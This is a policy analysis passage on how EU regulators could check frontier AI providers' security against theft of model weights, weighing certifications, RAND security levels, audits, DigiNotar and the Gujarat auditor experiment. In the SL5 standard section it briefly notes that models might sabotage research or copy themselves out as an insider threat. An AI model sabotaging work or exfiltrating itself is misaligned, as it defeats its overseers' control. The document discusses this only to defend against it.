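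The report is better evidence than an ISO certificate in one respect, because it lists the auditor's tests and any failures. For example, it could show the AI Office that 3 of 25 sampled former employees had kept their access for more than a week after leaving. Auditors can still give a favourable overall opinion if they consider such failures minor. The AI Office would have to request the report, since companies usually share it only with customers under a confidentiality agreement.

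A SOC 2 report concerns the commitments a company makes to its customers, who mostly care about their own data and whether the service works. This is a weakness especially for AI developers, because the theft of a model's parameters may not directly harm any customer. A provider could therefore have an excellent report on how it protects customers' prompts, even if the report hardly covers its research network.

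OpenAI's ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits are decent evidence that it manages security systematically, but weak evidence that it could stop a well-funded criminal group from stealing its models.

**ISO/IEC 42001** covers how an organisation governs its AI work, including its policies, division of responsibilities and assessment of effects on people. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against it. This improves the quality of the assessors, but they still check a management system, and a company with a good one can still store its model parameters insecurely. The standard's focus on AI can therefore make it seem stronger than it is. The European Commission also considers its goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

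**The ETSI baseline**, published by a European standards body, is more directly relevant. It sets security requirements for AI models and systems under 13 principles that run from design to disposal. These include tracking a model and its data, securing the infrastructure, and testing before release, preferably with independent testers. A companion document supplies part of the missing test method by explaining how to assess conformity.

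ETSI's baseline has to suit a small company with a customer-service bot as well as a frontier developer, so ETSI could not set it at the level needed to resist a particular well-resourced attacker. A provider of a frontier model that fails the baseline almost certainly falls short of "adequate" protection, but passing is much weaker evidence that its protection is adequate. A certification scheme also needs more than a method for assessing conformity, because somebody has to accredit assessors and issue and withdraw certificates.

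The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has written a catalogue of controls for AI. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives auditors procedures for checking those controls at companies that develop and train models. Auditors could use the procedures to make their checks more consistent, but not to find out whether an attacker could defeat the controls.

**Schemes under the EU Cybersecurity Act** are the only instruments in the table under which assessors routinely attack what they certify. The 2019 Act created a framework for EU-wide certificates. According to Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification*, the EU had adopted only the Common Criteria scheme by January 2026, and schemes for cloud services, 5G and digital identity had stalled.

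Under the Common Criteria scheme, a laboratory can certify the Trusted Platform Module that holds a provider's encryption keys. The certificate supports the claim that a thief who takes the server cannot extract the keys from the chip, but it does not cover an intruder on the running server.

The scheme also includes *site certification*, a little-known procedure that could be more relevant than the product certificates. Assessors examine the place where a manufacturer designs a product. The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a proposal to revise the 2019 Act, lists the physical, logical, procedural and personnel measures that protect a design's confidentiality and integrity there. A provider must protect a model in development in much the same way. Chip designs, like models, are valuable and easy to copy, so the procedure is a useful precedent. However, nobody has adapted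 it to training clusters with thousands of machines, and the proposal mentions it for manufacturers' products rather than AI models.

The EU could also certify companies that sell penetration testing, security audits and similar services. An amendment of 15 January 2025 allows future schemes for them, according to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity Act*. Such a scheme would help a provider choose a competent red team, but it would not specify how hard the team had to attack or what counted as a pass.

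### RAND's five security levels

Of these instruments, only the Common Criteria scheme grades security by the strength of the attacker. RAND's security levels also do this, for AI developers. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined them in the 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Measure 7.3 of the Code cites.

| Level | Attackers that the security should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
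| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable of those institutions in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

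The outside attacker at SL3 is almost identical to the minimum attacker in the Code's glossary, except that the glossary uses euros instead of dollars. Providers therefore have more of a shared standard than the word "goal" suggests, at least for attacks from outside, even though the drafters dropped SL3 as a required level.

Signatories must report how far their mitigations align with such guidance or with relevant international standards, though a statement such as "our mitigations align with SL3" gives little information. Under the Code's recitals, signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions.

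Nevo and colleagues listed benchmark measures for each of RAND's security levels. They did not turn the lists into an audit standard, which would have to specify what evidence shows that a measure works, how many measures may be missing, and who decides. Suppose one assessor finds 45 of 50 listed measures in place at a provider and reports that it has reached SL3. A second assessor hires a red team, which gets in through one of the five gaps, and reports that the same provider has not reached SL3. Both assessors can report these results using RAND's levels without breaking any rule.

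Attacks alone cannot settle such a disagreement either. Security at SL3 should *likely* stop the attacker. If "likely" means at least nine times out of ten, an assessor who wanted 95 percent confidence would need to see 29 independent attempts all fail, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. With a budget of $1 million each, the attempts could cost $29 million. They would also take years if they ran one after another, and the provider's systems would change in that time. At SL5, even a single full-scale attempt is not feasible.

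An assessment method therefore has to combine a few attacks with evidence about individual controls, and explain how to weigh the two. AI agents make repeated attacks cheaper. Repeating the UK AI Security Institute's attack on its simulated network 29 times, at a median of $168 a run, would cost less than $5,000. But the attempts would not be fully independent, because agents that use the same model tend to miss the same weaknesses.

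*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to turn a security level into requirements. It is an *overlay*, which selects and adapts controls from an existing catalogue, in this case NIST SP 800-53, which US government agencies use to secure their systems. The first version contains 43 controls in 10 families and is meant to protect against states by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff because a company has to plan these years ahead. A provider can install new login software in a month, but it cannot quickly move a finished data centre or vet a whole workforce.

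Choosing SP 800-53 as the catalogue has a practical advantage, because NIST already publishes assessment procedures for its controls. The procedures specify what to examine, whom to interview and what to test. Assessors could adapt them to the new standard instead of writing new ones.

The standard shares some of the Code's limits. Under its *Threat model*, the organisation itself designates which of its models have passed the capability thresholds that call for SL5. A company could therefore comply fully for the models it designates but leave out one that a foreign intelligence service wants. However, the standard treats models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct insider threat, and so covers a danger for which Appendix 4.5 lists no test.

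The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group behind the requirements as having more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. Industry involvement makes the requirements more likely to be workable for companies, but it also gives companies that would be audited a say in the criteria.

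The new standard's main drawback for the EU is that it covers the top level, SL5. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop the most sophisticated state attackers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort in the United States to reach that level, which suggests that companies would struggle to reach it alone. An auditor applying the SL5 standard today would mostly record how far each company falls short. A set of requirements for SL3 would be more useful to the AI Office, because it could check every signatory's security against the minimum attacker specified in the Code and expect some signatories to pass.

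### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, only a European harmonised standard gives providers of systemic-risk models a presumption of conformity. A private standard, even an excellent one, would have no special legal effect under the Act. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* confirms that the mechanism covers general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems (AI systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment).

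The Commission asks the European standards organisations to draft and publish a standard. It then checks whether the standard fits the law and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, to find a company that follows the standard non-compliant, authorities must show that it does not comply. If a standard covered model theft, for example, the AI Office would have to prove that a provider following it was inadequately protected, instead of asking the provider to show that it was secure.

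Standardisation for systemic-risk models has barely begun. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* concerns high-risk systems. It covers the cybersecurity of the finished system, such as whether someone can manipulate a recruitment tool, but not the security of a laboratory where a company trains a frontier model.

The work on high-risk systems also shows how long a standard can take. The two main standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up their joint AI committee in June 2021. More than four years later, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026, including having a small group of experts complete six of the most delayed drafts. The Commission's review will take additional time. If the Commission requested a standard on model theft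 now, providers would probably still be relying on the Code in 2029.

Article 41 of the AI Act, as originally adopted, lets the Commission write its own *common specifications* if the standards organisations refuse a request or fail to deliver. These specifications also give a presumption of conformity. But the Commission has to request a standard first, so it cannot yet use this power for model theft.

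A weak harmonised standard might not improve matters. Because a harmonised standard would supersede the Code, one modelled on ISO 27001 could replace red-teaming and integrity tests with an audit of paperwork. The presumption of conformity applies only to the parts of the duty that the standard covers, so the AI Office could argue that a standard without any testing leaves part of the duty uncovered. That argument would be stronger if the Commission's request had asked for a test method from the start.

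Under *Article 42*, on the European Commission's site, a high-risk system with a certificate under the EU Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. In 2026, lawmakers added a paragraph that gives a similar benefit to high-risk systems that meet certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Neither paragraph mentions general-purpose models.

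If a software company builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model and has the tool certified, the certificate could help the company meet its own duties. It would not help the model's provider show that the model is secure against theft, because the tool's assessor never sees the machines where the provider keeps the model's parameters.

High-risk systems also have established assessment procedures. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) examines how the choice of procedure affects the requirements for assessment bodies. The Act has no equivalent bodies for systemic-risk models, whose providers deal directly with the AI Office.

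A provider may still offer a certificate as ordinary evidence. A signatory to the Code can describe it in its Model Report, and a non-signatory can use it as part of its "alternative adequate means of compliance". The AI Office then decides how much weight to give it, which is work that a certification scheme was supposed to save.

### Certifying organisations under a revised Cybersecurity Act

The 2019 Cybersecurity Act covers products, services and processes, so it offers no certificate for a company's security as a whole. On 20 January 2026, the Commission proposed letting organisations certify their *cyber posture*, meaning how well they manage cybersecurity risks overall.

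That would at least allow certification to cover the right kind of thing, since protecting a model depends on staff, buildings and networks together. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity package* adds that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would write technical specifications where suitable standards do not exist. This matters for model theft, because no European standard on it exists or is being prepared.

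A certificate that counted under Article 55 would nevertheless require three further decisions after the law passed:

- ENISA and the Commission would have to create a posture scheme. The Commission plans to start with organisations under the NIS 2 Directive, such as energy and cloud companies.
- The scheme would have to address the theft of model parameters by a named attacker. A scheme for hospitals and power stations would naturally put more weight on keeping services running.
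- Lawmakers would have to give the certificate legal effect. The proposal's recitals explain that a certificate can create a presumption of conformity only where another EU law provides for it, and Article 55 does not.

Without the last of these, a provider could use a posture certificate to satisfy NIS 2 for its cloud business but gain no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Certification would also remain voluntary, so a provider with poor security could choose not to apply.

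The revision is still some way from becoming law. Tar and Newman (2026), in *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*, reported a provisional timetable in which a European Parliament committee votes in January 2027 and the full Parliament in March. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text. The Commission wants new schemes to take 12 months by default, so even a smooth process would be unlikely to produce a posture scheme before 2028. The Commission describes implementation of the current framework as "stalled", which is a reason to expect a longer wait.

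Member states are still changing the text. In *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks*, Kitson (2026) relayed a Politico report in early December that governments had dropped a power to designate whole countries as sources of cyber risk, out of concern about Chinese retaliation. Regulators would instead look at individual high-risk suppliers. This dispute is about equipment in critical infrastructure and does not affect the idea of posture certificates, but it may take up much of the negotiators' time.

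### Audits of frontier developers

Other proposals focus on who should do the auditing. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported in January that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The nonprofit argues that AI companies should undergo outside audits rather than be left to grade their own work.

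*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper led by AVERI, defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole organisation, including its information security and models it uses only internally.

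*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. Auditors examine particular systems for a limited time at AAL-1 and verify the company's claims continuously at AAL-4, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal. METR's review of AI-assisted research at Anthropic would probably rank near the bottom of the scale.

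AVERI's levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, whereas RAND's describe how strong an attacker the security should stop. A regulator would want to know both. A company could have SL4 security but only a superficial AAL-1 audit that barely supports the claim, while an AAL-4 audit could show conclusively that another company's security is only SL2.

Appendix 4.5 does not specify how deep an external security review should go, and AVERI's levels would help the AI Office do so. The levels do not supply security criteria, so even an auditor with perfect access would still need to know which attacker the company must stop and what evidence is enough.

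American lawmakers have moved faster than the EU towards mandatory audits. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. An annual duty would specify the frequency, which the Code describes only as "regular", and would apply however good the company's own experts were.

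The value of these audits for security will depend on the standard auditors apply. If they check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, a developer that promised little will pass easily. Assurance against a Security Goal that the developer chose itself has the same problem. The EU could immediately copy the requirements for annual audits and outside auditors, but it would need to find its criteria for resisting theft elsewhere.

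The US government has obtained voluntary commitments as well. Under a 29 September 2026 accord with the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to do so by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose auditors before they know the standards, which makes it harder to pick ones with the right skills. For example, a firm that is good at checking governance may have no staff who can test a data centre's security by simulating an attack.

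Those minimum standards could become useful to the EU if they address model theft and the government publishes them. For now, the accord gives the AI Office no criteria to use, but it could help the office obtain audit reports. Meta has not signed the Code, but four of the other companies or their subsidiaries have signed at least its security chapter. They could ask the same auditor to test their defences against the Code's minimum attacker. If the auditor counted as independent under the Code, the AI Office would normally receive the report.

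## Can assurance be credible without a certificate?

Until someone creates a certificate for resisting model theft, the AI Office and the public have to decide how far to believe providers' accounts of their own security. A sceptic might argue as follows:

1. The provider chooses which attackers it defends against.
2. The provider chooses and pays the people who test its defences.
3. No common criteria let anyone compare one provider's results with another's.
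4. Outsiders cannot see the results.
5. Therefore the provider's assurance deserves little trust.

This argument is strong against a provider's press release announcing that it has tested its security thoroughly, but weaker against the evidence that the AI Office can obtain.

### Whether the premises hold

Samwald and colleagues require every Security Goal to cover the ten-person group, but beyond that minimum the provider largely decides whether to expect, say, a foreign intelligence service. This choice affects what the assurance covers more than whether it is true. A watchmaker that guarantees a watch to a depth of 30 metres has chosen the depth, but the guarantee can still be reliable, and it misleads buyers only if the watchmaker leaves out the depth. The AI Office knows which attacker the provider has in mind because it receives the Security Goal with the Model Report, but readers of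 OpenAI's public framework can't tell, since the framework names no attacker.

Providers usually choose and pay their testers, and testers who want repeat business have a reason to go easy on the client. This makes a clean report less convincing to the AI Office. The Office can still mostly believe the weaknesses that a paid tester reports, because a tester who wanted to please the client would hardly invent an open route to the model's parameters.

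The best reply to the sceptic is that a company that has spent hundreds of millions of euros on a model does not want it stolen, so it has a good reason to hire testers who try hard. However, the company's interests differ from the public's. If criminals steal a model and use it to attack hospitals, the provider loses some sales, but the patients suffer most of the harm. A provider that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security. This gap between private and public interests grows as a model ages, because an outdated model earns the provider very little but may still be useful to criminals.

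A provider may also want to keep its model's weaknesses private. It could hire rigorous testers to find them, then tell the regulator only about a less demanding test. Legal liability is meant to prevent this. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million if it misleads the AI Office, but if the chance of discovery is only 2 percent, the expected fine is at most €6 million.

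Liability also works better against specific claims than vague ones. A single leaked email could disprove "outsiders attacked our research network for 12 weeks from 3 March and did not reach the parameters", while hardly anyone could disprove "we regularly red-team our infrastructure". The AI Office should therefore press providers for specific claims, even if it can check only a few of them.

The lack of common criteria is a problem, though not in every case. If testers copied a marker file unnoticed, the AI Office can see that something is wrong without knowing how other providers did. It needs a comparison when the result is less clear, for instance to judge whether five testers working for six weeks is thorough or lax. After reading a dozen reports, its staff will know what is normal in the industry, but normal security may still be inadequate.

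The public cannot see the results, but the AI Office receives unredacted Model Reports and can demand the test reports behind them. People who rely on this oversight are trusting the AI Office to ask the right questions and understand the answers, and they cannot check whether it does because the answers are confidential.

The sceptic's conclusion is therefore about right for the public, but it holds for the AI Office only while the office relies on providers' summaries. If the office obtains the full reports, including those on exercises in which the testers succeeded, it can have good reasons to trust some providers more than others.

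### What a failed break-in proves

Even an honest report of a failed attack proves less than it seems to. Suppose testers attack a provider *n* times, and each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success. The chance that all the attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, a long run of failures would be surprising. Statisticians often call a result surprising if it had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the largest chance of success that the failures do not rule out:

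*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95 percent upper bound.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Four failures in a row are compatible with defences that an attacker would beat half the time, since such an attacker would still have a 1 in 16 chance of failing all four attempts. The true chance of success may be much lower than the bound, but that cannot be established from the count alone. A provider that ran one exercise a year would need 59 years to bring the bound down to 5 percent. Even a 5 percent chance per attempt is worrying if many attackers try, because ten independent attempts would have a 40 percent chance of at least one success.

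Real exercises are also not independent. If a provider hires the same firm four times, its testers bring the same habits and tools each time. A firm that never thinks of attacking through a software supplier will miss that route in all four exercises. In the extreme case, the later failures add no evidence to the first, and the bound stays at 95 percent.

The exercises also differ from one another. The provider changes its network between them, and one may cover the data centre while the next covers only the office. Some differences help the provider, such as fixes it made after the previous test. But most testers have less time than real thieves, so the bound describes the chance that an attacker weaker than a real thief would succeed.

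Why an attack failed is more informative than how many failed. Suppose two providers each report one failed attack. At the first, the testers tried for eight weeks to get from the office network to the research network and failed. The control team then gave them access to the research network, where security staff noticed them within an hour and locked them out. At the second, the testers found a route to the model's parameters a day before the test ended and ran out of time to use it. The first provider has evidence that two separate defences work, but the second has evidence that a thief with another week would probably have succeeded.

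### DigiNotar, a certified company

A certificate would not by itself make assurance credible. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued electronic signatures with legal force and *digital certificates*, files that let a browser check that a website is genuine. It held an audit certificate for its own operations.

PricewaterhouseCoopers had audited DigiNotar using a European standard, ETSI TS 101 456. Dutch law presumed that a company that met the standard also met most of the statutory requirements, much as a harmonised standard would give AI providers a presumption of conformity. An audit opinion quoted on a Mozilla mailing list (2011) stated that DigiNotar had "maintained effective controls" to protect its keys.

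The security company Fox-IT investigated the breach and published its final report, *Black Tulip*, in 2012. It found that an intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and created the first fake certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered this on 19 July, when an automatic check that had stopped working ran again. The investigators identified 531 fake certificates. An attacker used one of them to impersonate Google and intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

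An auditor working from a checklist could have approved DigiNotar's network zones and server room. Fox-IT found that the layout of the zones followed best practice, and the issuing servers stood in a locked room behind a biometric hand scanner. But the firewall between the zones had many exceptions, and the intruder tunnelled through other compromised machines. All eight issuing servers belonged to a single Windows domain, so one username and a weak password gave access to all of them. A penetration tester who cracked that password would have discovered this.

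The Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, ended DigiNotar's registration, and the company's bankruptcy trustee objected. The trustee pointed out that the auditors had never criticised the shared domain. OPTA answered in its decision on the objection, *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012), that an auditor's silence about a security measure does not prove the measure is adequate. The trustee also argued that Fox-IT was not independent, because DigiNotar had hired it. OPTA replied that any bias would at most have made the report too favourable to DigiNotar, and the same reasoning supports believing a paid tester who reports bad results.

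OPTA added that the lack of antivirus software and central logging broke the rules regardless of the break-in. So an inspector who looked at the servers could in principle have found these violations before the break-in. Instead, government bodies had relied heavily on the audit reports, according to the *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2012), a letter to parliament from the Dutch interior ministry. The certificate may have made DigiNotar's supervisors less watchful.

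Under the changes announced in the letter, auditors would have to examine the actual IT systems as well as how a company managed them. They would also have to report which standard they had checked and what they had found; previously, they had reported only deviations. Companies issuing certificates for government use now had to undergo penetration tests every year and automatic security scans every month. The government therefore kept certification but added some of the attack testing already called for in Appendix 4.5 of the Code.

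The DigiNotar breach shows that a company can hold a security certificate and still be insecure. One breach cannot show that certificates are useless, since nobody knows how many break-ins the audits prevented elsewhere. But an AI provider with a similar certificate and no red-teaming would deserve less trust than an uncertified provider with a report from demanding red-team tests.

### What happened when auditors no longer depended on their clients

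A certificate would not automatically solve the problem of who pays the tester either, because companies usually hire their own certification auditors. The best evidence on this problem comes from audits of industrial pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

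Plants there had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution every year. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than the cost of sampling and analysis. This suggests that some auditors did not take all the samples.

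The experiment covered 473 plants. About half of them kept the old system, and for the others the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They had independent engineers repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

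Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For fine-particle air pollution, auditors reported 7 percent of readings above the limit, while back-checks found 59 percent above it. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors.

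The plants' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect, though auditors' reports changed sharply when the accuracy bonus began. Gujarat's regulator reformed its audit system in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* explains that the new rules require random assignment and checks on the auditors' work.

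The basic lesson probably transfers to AI security. Testers who depend on a client's goodwill face the same temptation whether they measure smoke or attack a network, and Gujarat shows that certified auditors can give in to it on a large scale. But there are good reasons not to expect effects of the same size:

- Other engineers can measure a chimney again ten days later and expect a similar reading. If a second red team succeeds where another failed, the first may have been lenient, unlucky or less skilled.
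- Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part each year in Gujarat. The EU has only a handful of frontier providers, and few teams are qualified to attack them, so a random draw would often pick a firm that already works for the provider or one of its competitors.
- A polluting plant saves money by polluting, while an AI provider suffers from a theft. The 29 percent figure is therefore probably too pessimistic as a guess about security testers.
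- Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity and often did. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so providers do not yet know how it will respond to a bad report.

Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The experiment is good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the tester, but only weak evidence of how large the effect is.

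### Whether to write a standard now

If both certificates and self-arranged tests can fail, the EU could try to write a better standard that includes attack testing. Some would argue that it is too early to write one.

Their best argument is that a fixed checklist would soon be out of date. Providers would install whatever was on the list, leaving attackers to look for what was missing. The Dutch letter supports this worry. It describes the rules for companies like DigiNotar as carefully designed for the threats of their time, but those threats had since grown considerably. AI security is changing faster than that. Within two generations of models, the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range went from never being beaten to being beaten every time.

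However, a standard could specify how to test security instead of listing controls. It could define the type of attacker, how long the testers must try, which systems they may attack and what they must report, and let the provider choose its defences. It would still need regular updates, but mainly to the description of the attacker. When its own rules became outdated, the Dutch government kept them and promised to update them faster.

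Another objection is that very few people are qualified to assess a frontier developer. A mandatory certificate could create long queues, or push the work to firms that can review policies but can't break into a research cluster. The Dutch interior ministry rejected a full state takeover of audits because it feared draining scarce expertise from private companies. But the shortage exists partly because there is no standard, and security firms have little reason to train people for an assessment that nobody has defined. The EU could start with a voluntary pilot for two or three providers and make the standard mandatory only once enough teams have experience.

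The concern about concentrated secrets is harder to answer. If three firms assessed every provider, an attacker who broke into one firm could learn how to steal from several providers. Keeping the detailed findings on the providers' own machines would reduce this risk but not remove it, because assessors would remember what they had seen. Some concentration is unavoidable, since the AI Office already receives every signatory's unredacted security descriptions.

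On balance, it is too early for a mandatory certificate but not for a common test method. If providers tried out a poor method in 2027, its flaws would become apparent, and the EU could correct them before anything depended on a pass or fail.

### Partial remedies

The AI Office could make assurance more credible in the meantime. Each of these remedies would weaken one of the sceptic's first three premises.

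| Remedy | Objection it weakens | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator-chosen testers | The provider chooses and pays the tester | Few qualified teams; may need a change in the law |
| Minimum attacker profile | The provider chooses the attacker | Providers may treat the minimum as enough |
| Shared report template | Nobody can compare results | Dishonest testers can fill it in too |
| Retest by a second team | A friendly tester can hide a weakness | Extra cost; systems change between tests |
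| Confidential peer comparison | Nobody can compare results | Every provider may be weak |

*Regulator-chosen testers* would come closest to the Gujarat reforms. The AI Office could keep a list of vetted firms, choose one for each provider and pay it from a fund that all providers contribute to. A provider could reject a firm that worked for a competitor. The AI Office can already appoint experts to evaluate a model, but it has no clear power to send them into a provider's offices or data centres. A full red-team exercise would therefore need the provider's consent or a new law.

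A minimum attacker profile already exists for outside criminals. The AI Office could add one for insiders, such as an engineer with ordinary research access, six months and help from a criminal group. It could also require the strongest models to withstand a specified state attacker. The DigiNotar case shows why a company should not decide alone which attackers to prepare for. Notaries founded DigiNotar to serve Dutch customers, and it may not have expected an intruder who wanted to spy on people in Iran.

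*A shared report template* would be easy to introduce. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample Framework based mainly on the Code and written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. A template for test results could be much shorter. It would need the dates, the attacker the testers imitated, the systems they could and could not attack, the person-weeks they spent, any help they received, the furthest point they reached, how long the defenders took to notice, and which weaknesses remain open. A template makes reports comparable but does not make them honest, as Gujarat's auditors showed when they filed false readings in a standard format.

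*A retest by a second team* can reveal what the first one missed. DigiNotar hired a security firm on 25 July 2011, and two days later the firm reported that the intruder had compromised one of the issuing servers. Fox-IT later found that the intruder had compromised all eight. The first firm had far less time, so the difference does not show that it was lenient, but DigiNotar spent most of August believing that it had contained the problem. The AI Office could pick one in five of an AI provider's exercises at random for a retest, as with the back-checks in Gujarat, so that every tester would know that someone else might soon try the same attack. The retest should take place before the provider changes its systems, and the second team should not see the first team's report until it has finished its own tests.

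Under *confidential peer comparison*, the AI Office would tell each provider how it compares with the others. A security chief might learn that the typical provider noticed its red team within 40 minutes, while the chief's own company took nine hours. That could help the chief get a bigger budget. There are so few providers that a security chief could easily guess which competitor was behind an individual figure, so the AI Office would have to share only medians or ranges.

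None of these remedies would let the public see the results. The AI Office could partly address this by publishing a short annual summary, without company names, of how many providers had tested their live systems, how many red teams had reached their target, and how many of the weaknesses they found were still unfixed after six months. These totals would give the public more information than any provider has published so far and would be of little use to thieves.

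The remedies would also work better together. Duflo and colleagues argue that back-checks alone give auditors only a weak reason to be honest if plants can still choose who audits them, because a reputation for leniency still attracts clients. Similarly, a retest of an AI provider is hard to interpret if the two teams imitated different attackers, and a peer comparison is meaningless if every provider measures something different. The AI Office should therefore start with the template and the attacker profile, which it could recommend in guidance without waiting for a new law.
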